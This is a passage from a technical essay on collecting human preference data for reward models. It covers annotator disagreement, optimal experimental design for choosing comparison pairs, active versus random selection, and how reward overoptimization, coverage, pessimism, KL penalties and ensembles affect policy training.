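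At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts. A developer can see whether annotators split on those responses, although a share based on ten people has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM. The developer can link each person's choices to estimate that person's feature weights and distinguish some disagreements that are hidden when votes are anonymous. Annotators explained 44% of their choices, which helps show which difference mattered when responses differ in several ways.

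Infinity-Chat, the dataset that accompanies *Artificial Hivemind*, has fewer prompts but more judgments of each item. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. Reward models' scores matched average human ratings less closely when annotators disagreed about the responses or considered them similar in quality. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations usually fall when the items being ranked are close together.

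Community Alignment also has gaps. The team told the model that wrote the shared prompts to avoid several sensitive subjects, including politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health. Requests for help with grief probably count as mental or emotional health, so they may appear only among the prompts that annotators wrote themselves. All annotators had to know some English, and most had a degree. The team made subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

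### Other ways to widen the pool

People can write candidates that no model would generate. In the pilot for the Community Alignment study, researchers asked participants for their own preferred replies, which could have revealed a dimension that the researchers had missed. *CommunityBench* (2026) takes candidates from Reddit instead. It selects comments relevant to the request, rejects any too similar to one already chosen, and mixes popular with unpopular comments and positive with negative ones.

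Human-written comments differ in many ways at once, including spelling, humor and effort, so it may be hard to tell which difference decided a vote. It is also becoming hard to be sure that a person wrote a given comment. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot of human responses because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Using responses from several strong models avoids obvious differences in quality. For *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), eight leading models answered each of 10,402 prompts. The researchers simulated users by giving different weights to ten existing reward models. A majority of these simulated users preferred the same response on only about half of the prompts. But this is weak evidence that real people would disagree, since *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models often score different responses highest even when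 they are trained on the same preference data.

Another option is to have a model answer as people with different backgrounds. When Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model 1,000 personas, a majority preferred the same response on nearly 90% of prompts, so the personas agreed far more than the simulated users did. Personas may work better for writing responses than for judging them. However, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can fall back on stereotypes, and that a varied set of responses can include views nobody in the population holds.

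Variety in wording can also be mistaken for variety in ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of variety, the effective number of dimensions that the embeddings occupied, rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. A developer who needs people to disagree about content should therefore count the ideas or values in the responses as well as measure how similar the responses are.

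Changing the language may also change the values that responses express. Some of the models in the Community Alignment study shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, a small Llama model emphasized civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating responses in one language and translating them into another, though they did not test this.

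The most controlled method is to write one response and change a single attribute. For the grieving user, a developer could write a short secular reply, add practical advice to make a second version, then add the same prayer to each to make two more. Detail and religiosity are uncorrelated across these four replies, so comparisons between them can separate the two attributes' weights. The developer should also record who made each choice, because anonymous totals can still hide the split over religion.

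Edited replies can sound unnatural, and annotators who would have welcomed a sincere prayer may reject one that was clumsily added. The Community Alignment work shows signs of this problem. Participants in the United States usually chose the default reply, although three of the four options were curated. They may have preferred its values, or it may have been a better answer. The irrelevant mentions of sustainability that Movva and colleagues found in the dataset may also come from asking a model for diverse values on prompts where values hardly matter.

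To test whether the instructions given to the model made a religious reply worse, a developer can add a secular reply written under the same instructions. If the model's default reply is also secular and annotators prefer it to both, the instructions probably made the replies worse, and the votes against the religious reply are little evidence of the annotators' views on religion.

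## Choosing which pairs to show

Ten responses to one prompt form 45 possible pairs, so 10,000 such prompts give 450,000 pairs, far more than most developers can pay people to label. In statistics, a plan for allocating a limited number of labels is called an experimental design.

### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose replies differ in only one feature, which has weight w, and the two replies in a pair differ by x units of it. The Fisher information about w from one vote is then x² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better reply wins. A larger x makes the vote more sensitive to w but also makes the outcome more predictable.

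| Difference in reward | Share choosing the better reply | Information, relative to the best pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% |

A pair is most informative when its replies differ in reward by about 2.4, at which 92% of votes go to the better reply. It gives about 7.5 times as much information as a pair that differs by 0.5. In the grief example, where the weight on detail is 0.5, the best pairs differ by 4.8 units of detail. A hundred comparisons of replies one unit apart gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.9. A hundred comparisons of replies 4.8 units apart would narrow it to between 0.35 and 0.65.

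A popular rule, entropy sampling, picks the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict under the current model. With one feature, that is a pair of identical replies, and a vote between them provides no information. The rule makes more sense with several features, because large differences can offset each other. Someone with b = +2 is equally likely to choose a religious reply or a secular one with four more units of detail, but their vote is very informative about how they weigh detail against religion.

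The 92% figure depends on the logistic curve and on careful annotators. If 10% of answers are random clicks, the best difference falls to about 2, and its advantage over a difference of 0.5 shrinks from a factor of 7.5 to 5.7.

### D-optimal designs and the equivalence theorem

With several weights, the information is a matrix, and the developer needs a single number to maximize. Let λᵢ be the share of the labels that goes to pair i, and xᵢ the feature difference in that pair. The information per label is

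M(λ) = Σ λᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

A D-optimal design uses the shares that give this matrix the largest determinant. In large samples, this makes the joint confidence region for the weights as small as possible, because the region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. Measuring length in characters instead of words does not change which design is D-optimal. It can change which design is best under A-optimality, an alternative that minimizes the sum of the variances of the weights. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality partly because it avoids inverting the matrix.

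In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved an equivalence theorem that gives a simple test. If there are d weights, a design is D-optimal if and only if

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀ M(λ)⁻¹ xᵢ ≤ d for every pair i in the pool.

The left side is large when the design leaves the reward difference in pair i uncertain and a vote on that pair would reveal a lot about it. If it exceeds d for some pair, moving labels to that pair improves the design. The average of the left side over the labels is always exactly d, so no design can push its largest value below d. The theorem therefore equates two problems:

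maximize det M(λ) ⇔ minimize the largest pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀ M(λ)⁻¹ xᵢ.

The design that estimates all the weights together most precisely also makes the worst prediction as precise as possible, measured relative to the noise in a vote. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved their result for linear regression, where every answer is equally noisy. It also holds for choices once the developer fixes a value for each pᵢ.

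The four edited replies to the grieving user are either short or detailed and either secular or religious, with one unit between the levels of each feature. Suppose every pᵢ is 1/2. If the developer uses half the labels on pairs that differ only in detail and half on pairs that differ only in religiosity, the left side is 4 for the detailed religious reply against the short secular one, which is above the limit of 2. If the developer instead uses half the labels on that pair and half on the detailed secular reply against the short religious one, the left side is 2 for both of these pairs and 1 for pairs that differ in one feature, so the design is D-optimal. With the same number of labels, the variance of each weight is half what it was under the first design.

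The improved design uses only two distinct pairs, so the developer cannot learn from it whether a prayer is worth less in a detailed reply than in a short one. D-optimal designs often have this weakness, because each is optimal only for the model the developer supplies. Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities*, note that D-optimal designs for the logit model may include odd questions whose options differ only in a quantitative attribute. They obtained more reasonable designs by allowing the utilities of the options to be correlated.

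### Designs for particular predictions

A developer may care more about certain predictions than about the weights. A V-optimal design minimizes the average variance of the predicted reward difference over a list of target pairs, and a G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance.

Suppose each pair in the pool varies one of 100 features, all by the same amount, and every pᵢ is 1/2. A D-optimal design gives each feature 1% of the labels. If only five features matter for the intended use, a V-optimal design gives each of the five 20% of the labels, which cuts the variance of their estimated weights by a factor of 20. The developer then learns nothing about the other 95, which is a problem if the use changes.

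Sometimes the developer only needs to know which response in each pair is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal and G-optimal designs waste labels on this task, because they depend on how wide a confidence interval is but not on where it lies. For example, an estimated reward difference of 2 ± 1.5 has a clear sign, even though it is less precise than an estimate of 0.2 ± 0.5, whose sign is still unknown. Their greedy method therefore picks the pair whose margin of error most exceeds the size of its estimated difference.

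They prove that the greedy method can need far fewer labels than a rule that always picks the widest interval. Suppose 100 pairs each depend on a separate weight, with a reward difference of 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs about 10,000 labels to get every sign right, and the greedy method needs about 200. Near-ties need many labels here because the goal is a perfect ranking. If the goal is a good policy, misordering two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 does little harm, so there is less reason to label near-ties.

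### Designing without knowing the weights

Every pᵢ in these formulas depends on the weights the developer is trying to estimate. Suppose the developer believes the weight on detail is 0.5 and chooses pairs that differ by 4.8 units. If the weight is really 1.5, almost every vote goes the same way, and each vote gives only about 9% of the information that a vote on the best pair would.

One approach is to choose pairs as if people were equally likely to prefer either response. *Computing Nash equilibria for product design* (2025) describes a simulated study of consumers with varied tastes that did this by setting all the weights to zero when constructing its questions. This is safe when reward differences are modest, but it overestimates how much can be learned from pairs with an obvious winner.

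Another option is to put a prior distribution on the weights, as *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026) describes. The usual Bayesian D-optimal design maximizes the average logarithm of the determinant over the prior. If the weight on detail is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the design uses pairs that differ by about 2.4 units. These pairs give 58% of the best possible information if the weight is 0.5 and 76% if it is 1.5.

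A method that needs less computation averages the information matrix first, then maximizes the determinant of the average. *Expected Weighted D-optimal Designs for Experiments with Mixed Factors* (2025) recommends averaging over estimates from a pilot study if there is one, and over a prior otherwise. In the example with two possible weights, this method picks pairs that differ by about 4.7 units. Each vote can give far more information under the smaller weight, so that weight dominates the average, and the design does badly if the weight is 1.5. The two methods will differ less when the prior is narrower.

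The third remedy is to proceed in batches. The developer labels some pairs, fits the weights, uses them to calculate each pᵢ and then chooses the next batch. A poor first guess then wastes only the first batch. However, standard confidence intervals may fail when earlier answers influence later questions. Zhao and Jun's theoretical algorithm deals with this by repeating all the chosen questions and fitting the final model only to the new answers.

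### Active selection step by step

Machine learning researchers call this batch-by-batch approach active learning. The methods differ mainly in how they score a candidate pair.

**Expected information gain** measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, write it as a difference between two entropies:

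gain = H(answer) − average over possible weights of H(answer, given the weights).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain even if the developer knew the weights. Suppose a developer wants to find out whether a user has b = +2 or b = −2, and considers both equally likely.

| Question | Chance that the first reply wins | Total entropy | Expected gain |
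|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally detailed secular replies | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Religious against equally detailed secular | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Religious with four extra units of detail against secular | 74% | 0.83 bits | 0.26 bits |

Entropy sampling rates the first two questions equally, although the answer to the first gives no information about b. Fukuda and Inoue also multiply the gain by the estimated probability that the person answers, so a question with a gain of 0.8 bits that half of people skip is worth less than one with a gain of 0.5 bits that 90% answer.

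**Disagreement between models** is a rough substitute when the developer cannot calculate a distribution over the weights. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels and picks pairs on which their predictions differ. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues attach many small networks to one frozen language model and measure uncertainty by the standard deviation of the networks' scores.

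The method can miss the comparisons that the developer most needs annotators to judge. Suppose the pool contains religious replies but annotators have not yet judged any. If training penalizes large weights, every network sets b to about 0. All the networks then predict that a prayer makes no difference, so the rule gives no priority to pairs that would test this.

**The Fisher-information method** of Shen and colleagues applies D-optimality to a neural reward model. It repeats five steps:

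1. Train a small network to predict rewards from embeddings of the prompt and response.
2. Treat the outputs of its last hidden layer as the features, since the reward is a weighted sum of them.
3. For each candidate pair, calculate the feature difference and the predicted probability p.
4. Pick a batch whose information matrix has a large determinant.
5. Collect the labels and retrain the whole network.

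Finding the best batch exactly would mean searching an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues instead calculate how fast the determinant of the whole pool's matrix changes with the weight on each pair, and choose the pairs with the highest rates. Up to a constant, this rate is the left side of Kiefer and Wolfowitz's test, with the whole pool as the design. The shortcut is fast, but it can pick several near-duplicates because it scores each pair separately. A second version also counts the information from earlier batches.

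They compared eight selection methods on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts of HH-RLHF, using responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B. In each round, the method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and a golden reward model labeled them. The two D-optimal versions ranked test responses most accurately and gave the most stable results. They did better with small batches and frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons across prompts helped every method, and it helped entropy sampling the most. Responses to different prompts usually differ in more features, so pairs with uncertain outcomes are less likely to be near-copies.

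The last layer contains only the information the network has learned to use. If the network has learned to ignore religion, religious and secular replies may have nearly the same features in that layer, and the method will underestimate the value of comparing them.

### Creating new options

All these rules choose from existing responses, but a developer can also use uncertainty about the reward to decide what to generate. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) does this by randomized exploration. In each round, the developer estimates the weights from the answers so far, then draws a random set of weights that varies more in directions where the estimate is uncertain. The developer trains a policy to maximize the reward under the drawn weights and asks a person to compare its behavior with the previous policy's.

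In the grief example, the weight on detail would soon settle near 0.5, while b would keep varying widely because no comparison had tested it. Eventually the draw would include a large positive b, and the policy trained on it would produce replies that offer prayers. This works only if religiosity is among the features and training can find religious replies.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward per round shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Training a new policy for every question takes a lot of computation, and the person answering has to wait for it. A second version of the algorithm therefore collects pairs in batches and uses a D-optimal rule to choose which ones to show.

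*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) uses a V-optimal design to learn one user's taste in images. Four policies each build a prompt for an image generator in six steps, and at each step the user picks the best of four images. Because the user's weights on image features are unknown, the researchers plan as if the user were equally likely to pick any of the four. The information gained from each choice then depends only on how much the images' features differ, so the design makes the four policies differ from one another.

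The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini in place of a user, asking it to choose according to one of ten styles, such as watercolor or film noir. The learned weights predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near that level when they cut the training data from 300 choices to 60, but fell when the questions were random. A real user would probably be harder to predict than a model following a single style description.

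The environment can limit what a comparison reveals. A delivery robot cannot learn whether its owner minds it crossing grass if every route is paved. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the environment as well as the behavior. The system draws several plausible sets of weights and works out the best route under each. It then finds the pair with the highest expected information gain and searches for a simulated environment that maximizes this gain, for instance by turning a paved road into gravel.

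In simulations with ten artificial users, the correlation between estimated and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for moving a cup across a table and 0.906 for navigation. The researchers then told 25 people which behavior to prefer and had them answer six questions per task.

| Method | Table, median correlation | Navigation, median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
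| Random environments and random behavior | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Behavior based on the current best estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the first two methods on the table task was not statistically significant. In the navigation simulation, random environments with random behavior did as well as CRED, but people found those routes harder to compare.

The equivalent for a language model is to write new prompts. If a grieving user mentions that their mother prayed every night, the value of a religious reply is much clearer than if the user gives no background. Deliberately choosing such prompts could also avoid the problem in Community Alignment, where responses brought up sustainability on prompts to which it was irrelevant.

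### What selection cannot add

If every reply in the pool is secular, no pair gives information about b, so the determinant of M(λ) is zero for any shares λᵢ. Choosing which pairs to show can only change how the labels are divided among the directions already in the pool.

Software may hide this because the Bayesian version of D-optimality adds a multiple of the identity matrix to represent the prior, which keeps the determinant above zero. The calculation then returns a design even though the uncertainty about b is still exactly what the prior assumed. The developer should check the rank of the feature differences across the whole pool before choosing any pairs, and generate new responses if a direction is missing.

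### Designs for measuring differences between people

A design that works very well for estimating one shared reward can still be poor for showing how people differ. *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing* (2024) states that the standard logit designs assume all respondents have the same weights.

Suppose the developer has anonymous votes and wants to know whether the population is split between b = +2 and b = −2 or whether it is indifferent to religion. The table compares pairs in which the religious reply has varying amounts of extra detail. The last column gives roughly how many votes it takes to tell the two populations apart, by the same standard as in the earlier examples.

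| Extra detail in the religious reply | Win rate if people are split | Win rate if all are indifferent | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 1 unit | 55% | 62% | 200 |
| 4 units | 74% | 88% | 40 |

A developer estimating a single shared b might well choose the first kind of pair, since a vote with even odds gives the most information for a given feature difference. But that kind of pair is useless for detecting the split. The calculation for four units assumes that the logistic curve is right and that everyone's weight on detail is 0.5, so a developer should test several amounts of extra detail.

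The number of questions per person matters too. Suppose the developer can collect 1,000 votes on pairs of equally detailed replies, one of which is religious. Asking 1,000 people once gives the average vote share with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Asking 100 people ten times raises the standard error to 3.9 points, because differences in people's stable views average out less well across fewer people. But ten answers from each person let the developer detect the split in views, which single answers can't reveal, and place nearly everyone on the correct side of it.

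Economists and marketing researchers have built designs for this purpose. Zsolt Sándor and Michel Wedel derived the information matrix for the mixed logit in 2002. It has no closed form, so they approximated it by averaging over random draws from the distribution of weights. Their designs estimated the mixed logit more precisely than designs made for the ordinary logit. In 2005 they found that giving different people different sets of questions improved precision further. Michiel Bliemer and John Rose extended such designs in 2010 to allow for correlation between choices by the same person. All these designs need a guess about both the average and the spread of preferences, so a pilot study is even more useful here.

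Some active methods choose the annotator along with the pair. In the usual formulation, which Liu and colleagues describe, everyone shares one reward, but each annotator has a reliability that multiplies reward differences. The method favors annotators whose answers should be most informative. If the population is really divided, someone who consistently disagrees with the majority looks unreliable. The method would then stop asking that person, and the data would understate the disagreement.

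### When random selection does as well

Melikidze and colleagues compared rules for choosing pairs from a large and varied pool of responses. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, 30 language models each wrote a response, a rule picked two, and a language model judged them. They used the resulting data to train one model with DPO and a separate reward model. They tested the DPO model on four benchmarks and the reward model on RewardBench 2. The table gives the improvement over the starting model.

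| Rule for picking the pair | DPO benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely winners | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely winner and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Likely best and likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 on the DPO benchmarks and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, picking the most uncertain pair did worse than picking at random for DPO and no better for reward modeling. The two rules that select likely winners did worse than random on both. They come from research on finding the best option quickly, and they tend to pair two strong answers, which differ too little for the model to learn much from them.

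The last two rules select pairs with large differences in quality, and they did much better. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they gave better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. This agrees with the one-feature calculation, in which a clear difference is far more informative than a near-tie. But DPO also benefits directly from training on a good response marked as preferred, so some of the gain may not come from a better estimate of the reward. These rules are also a poor way to study disagreement, since they would seldom pair two equally good replies that differ only in religion.

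In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent benefit from active selection, even with a rule that favors large gaps. They used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on responses the models had just written. The active rule first picked the prompts with the most varied responses, judged by the responses' probabilities, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Models trained on these pairs had win rates similar to or lower than those of models trained on random pairs, across several judges and three kinds of task. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

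The active rule did help prevent collapse in the weakest setting. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points across runs. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. A second possible explanation is that the two studies used different pools. A selection rule can find many contrasting pairs among responses from thirty models of very different quality, but few among responses from one model answering in its usual way. If this explanation is right, spending money on a wider pool will often help more than using a cleverer rule.

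Apart from the user study of CRED, all these experiments used reward models, language models or simulated users as annotators, so they provide little evidence about whether people find the selected pairs confusing or tiring. A developer can test a selection rule cheaply by spending part of the labeling budget on random pairs and comparing a reward model trained on them with one trained on an equal number of selected pairs. The test set should also be random, because a rule can look good on the kind of pair it selects. Random pairs are also useful when no single reward fits all the votes, because the fitted ranking then depends on how often each pair appears, and active selection changes those proportions as a side effect.

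## Optimizing a policy beyond the compared responses

However the developer chooses the pairs, the reward model has to score responses that nobody compared. This matters most in policy training because training pushes the policy toward responses that score high, including those that score high by mistake.

Suppose the starting model offers the grieving user a prayer in 1% of its replies, but annotators saw none of those replies. The reward model has learned b = +2 because prayers resemble warm replies. If the replies are otherwise equally good and the penalty's weight β is 0.5, training raises the share of replies with a prayer from 1% to 36%. If β is 0.25, the share rises to 97%, although half the population has b = −2.

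Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, but the estimated rewards have a standard error of 0.16 for the 50 that are well tested and 1.0 for the 50 that are poorly tested. On average, the highest estimate is about 0.4 above the true reward in the first group and 2.2 above it in the second, so the response with the highest estimate overall is nearly always a poorly tested one. As Liu and colleagues point out, what matters is the error on the response the optimizer selects, which can be large even when the average error is small.

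### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized responses against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. If k is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

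k(a − ck) for picking the best of n responses, and k(a − c log k) for reinforcement learning,

where a and c are constants fitted separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. More comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow a curve of the same form as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

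These curves do not isolate the effect of missing support. The smaller models also had less capacity than the gold model and were trained on a limited number of labels, and either could cause the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. In their theory, every response has an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best estimate for a response that nobody compared is then just the overall average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, which limits how good the best known response can be. If a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most K, the average gain in reward is at most

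σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit on K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Their experiment covered this range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy. The theory underestimates generalization because real responses share features.

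### Covering every policy or one good policy

Coverage describes how well the compared responses represent those a trained policy will produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure it in *The Importance of Online Data* by dividing a response's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, which they assume generated the compared responses. A coverage condition requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every prompt and response.

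| Condition | Policies that must satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Global coverage | Every possible policy |
| Local coverage | Every policy within a given KL divergence of the starting model |
| Single-policy coverage | One good policy |

If the starting model gives a particular reply 1% of the time, the ratio for a policy that always gives it is 100. Global coverage is unrealistic for long texts, because a reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half under the starting model, has a ratio of about 10³⁰ for a policy that always writes it. Single-policy coverage only requires the starting model to write the good policy's responses reasonably often.

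Coverage is easier to achieve when responses share features. Song and colleagues give an example with a linear reward and three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Comparing only the first two determines how both compare with the third. If the second is preferred to the first, DPO can correctly raise the probability of the third while lowering the probabilities of both compared responses.

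### Pessimism with linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that single-policy coverage is enough if the developer is pessimistic, which means choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward instead of the highest estimated reward.

Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the compared pairs, where x is the feature difference. Let z be the average features of the best policy's responses minus those of some reference response. With n comparisons and d features, the pessimistic policy's reward falls short of the best policy's, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

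C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) × √( zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z ).

C is a constant, B limits the size of the weights, γ gets smaller as the range of possible rewards widens, and λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. If the developer reduces λ in proportion to 1/n, the first square root shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second square root is small if the comparisons cover the direction from the reference response to the best policy's responses, even if they don't cover other policies. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover.

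In the grief example, suppose every compared pair differs by one unit of detail and neither reply is religious. For a policy whose replies have three more units of detail than the reference, the second square root is about 3, so the bound shrinks toward zero. For a policy whose replies add a prayer, the second square root grows as fast as the first one shrinks, and the bound never falls below C × B. The theorem therefore guarantees a result close to the best secular policy, but it doesn't guarantee that secular replies are best.

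Without pessimism, even single-policy coverage may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest maximum-likelihood reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. With pessimism, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This failure can happen when Ford's condition does not hold. Suppose a poor response appears in only one comparison, against a response whose reward is 1 higher. The poor response has a 27% chance of winning, and if it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the model allows.

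The next table applies pessimism to two replies, with rewards measured relative to the starting model's usual reply.

| Reply | Estimated reward | Standard error | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely tested | +0.8 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Well tested | +0.3 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

The cautious rule picks the well-tested reply, although the barely tested reply has a 69% chance of being better if the errors are independent and the developer knows nothing else. Caution is still reasonable if a bad reply would do serious harm, or if the developer found the +0.8 estimate by searching through many barely tested replies, since part of it is then probably luck. About 180 votes comparing the barely tested reply with the usual one would reduce its standard error to 0.16. If the estimate stayed at +0.8, its lower bound would rise to about +0.5 and the rule would pick it.

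### What a penalty toward the starting model guarantees

Exact pessimism is impractical for a large neural network, so developers usually rely on the KL penalty, which gives some protection. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R/β. If the reward model's errors on the starting model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a policy with divergence K has an average overestimate at most s√(2K) higher than the starting model's. This second bound follows from the inequality Aouad and colleagues use to limit the gain in reward.

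The protection fails when a few errors are extreme. Suppose the reward model overestimates one reply by 11.6 units, and the starting model writes that reply once in a million times. The error adds only about 0.0001 to the mean squared error on the starting model's responses, so ordinary validation would miss it. With β = 1, the trained policy gives this reply about 10% of the time, which is about 100,000 times as often as before, yet the KL divergence is only about 1.0. Picking the best of seven responses has a slightly larger divergence, but it cannot make any response more than seven times as likely.

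The chi-squared divergence separates these two cases. It is the average, over the starting model's responses, of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is the one used to define coverage. It is about 9,700 for the policy that repeats the overestimated reply and 2.8 for picking the best of seven. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error is at most

√(1 + chi-squared divergence) × (root mean squared error on the starting model's responses).

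The multiplier is about 98 for the first policy and less than 2 for the second. A limit on the chi-squared divergence therefore restricts how much optimization can amplify errors, even extreme ones. But the limit also makes it harder for the policy to adopt a good response that is rare.

Neither penalty reveals the reward model's errors on responses that the starting model writes but annotators never see, such as the prayers that rose from 1% to 36% of replies. Both penalties measure distance from the starting model, which may differ from the models that wrote the compared responses. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

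### Why DPO needs broader coverage

DPO comes from the same penalized objective, but it trains only on the compared responses and never samples from the new policy. Suppose the starting model gives replies A and B half the time each and never gives reply C, and the comparisons include only A and B. A policy that gives A 60% of the time, B 40% and C 0% has the same DPO loss as one that gives A 6%, B 4% and C 90%, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's.

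Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even when DPO's implicit reward is almost exactly right for A and B. The policy can still put some probability on C, which makes its KL divergence infinite. Real language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the divergence would be very large rather than infinite.

Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is enough for DPO. The shortfall is at most a constant times the global coverage ratio times √ε, where ε is the mean squared reward error on the starting model's responses. For reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model, the bound uses the smaller local coverage ratio instead. The bounds differ because reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and can directly penalize it for moving away from the starting model. The local ratio can still be enormous, as in the example of the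 one-in-a-million reply. They conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The proposed remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO, calculated from fresh, unlabeled samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

Song and colleagues call such training "online" because the policy writes new responses, even though the training collects no new preference data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the term for methods that do. The distinction matters in the grief example because, if the reward model has learned b = 0 from secular comparisons, having it score a million new prayers provides no evidence about what people want.

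### What ensembles fix

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same task. The developer can average their scores, use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty proportional to their disagreement. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models, and the other two methods discourage the policy from producing responses on which the models disagree.

Averaging the scores of several reward models does not remove the errors they share. Suppose each of ten reward models has an error with standard deviation 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging lowers the standard deviation of the error only to 0.91, and even an infinite number of such models would lower it only to 0.89. The ten models' scores for a response typically differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.45, so using their disagreement to estimate the uncertainty would give about half the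 true value.

If religiosity never varied in the compared responses, all the models may set b to 0 and agree perfectly about prayers. A penalty on disagreement then treats the least tested prediction as the most certain. Reward models built from the same pretrained network are especially likely to share such errors. *Helping or Herding?* concluded that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of reward errors.

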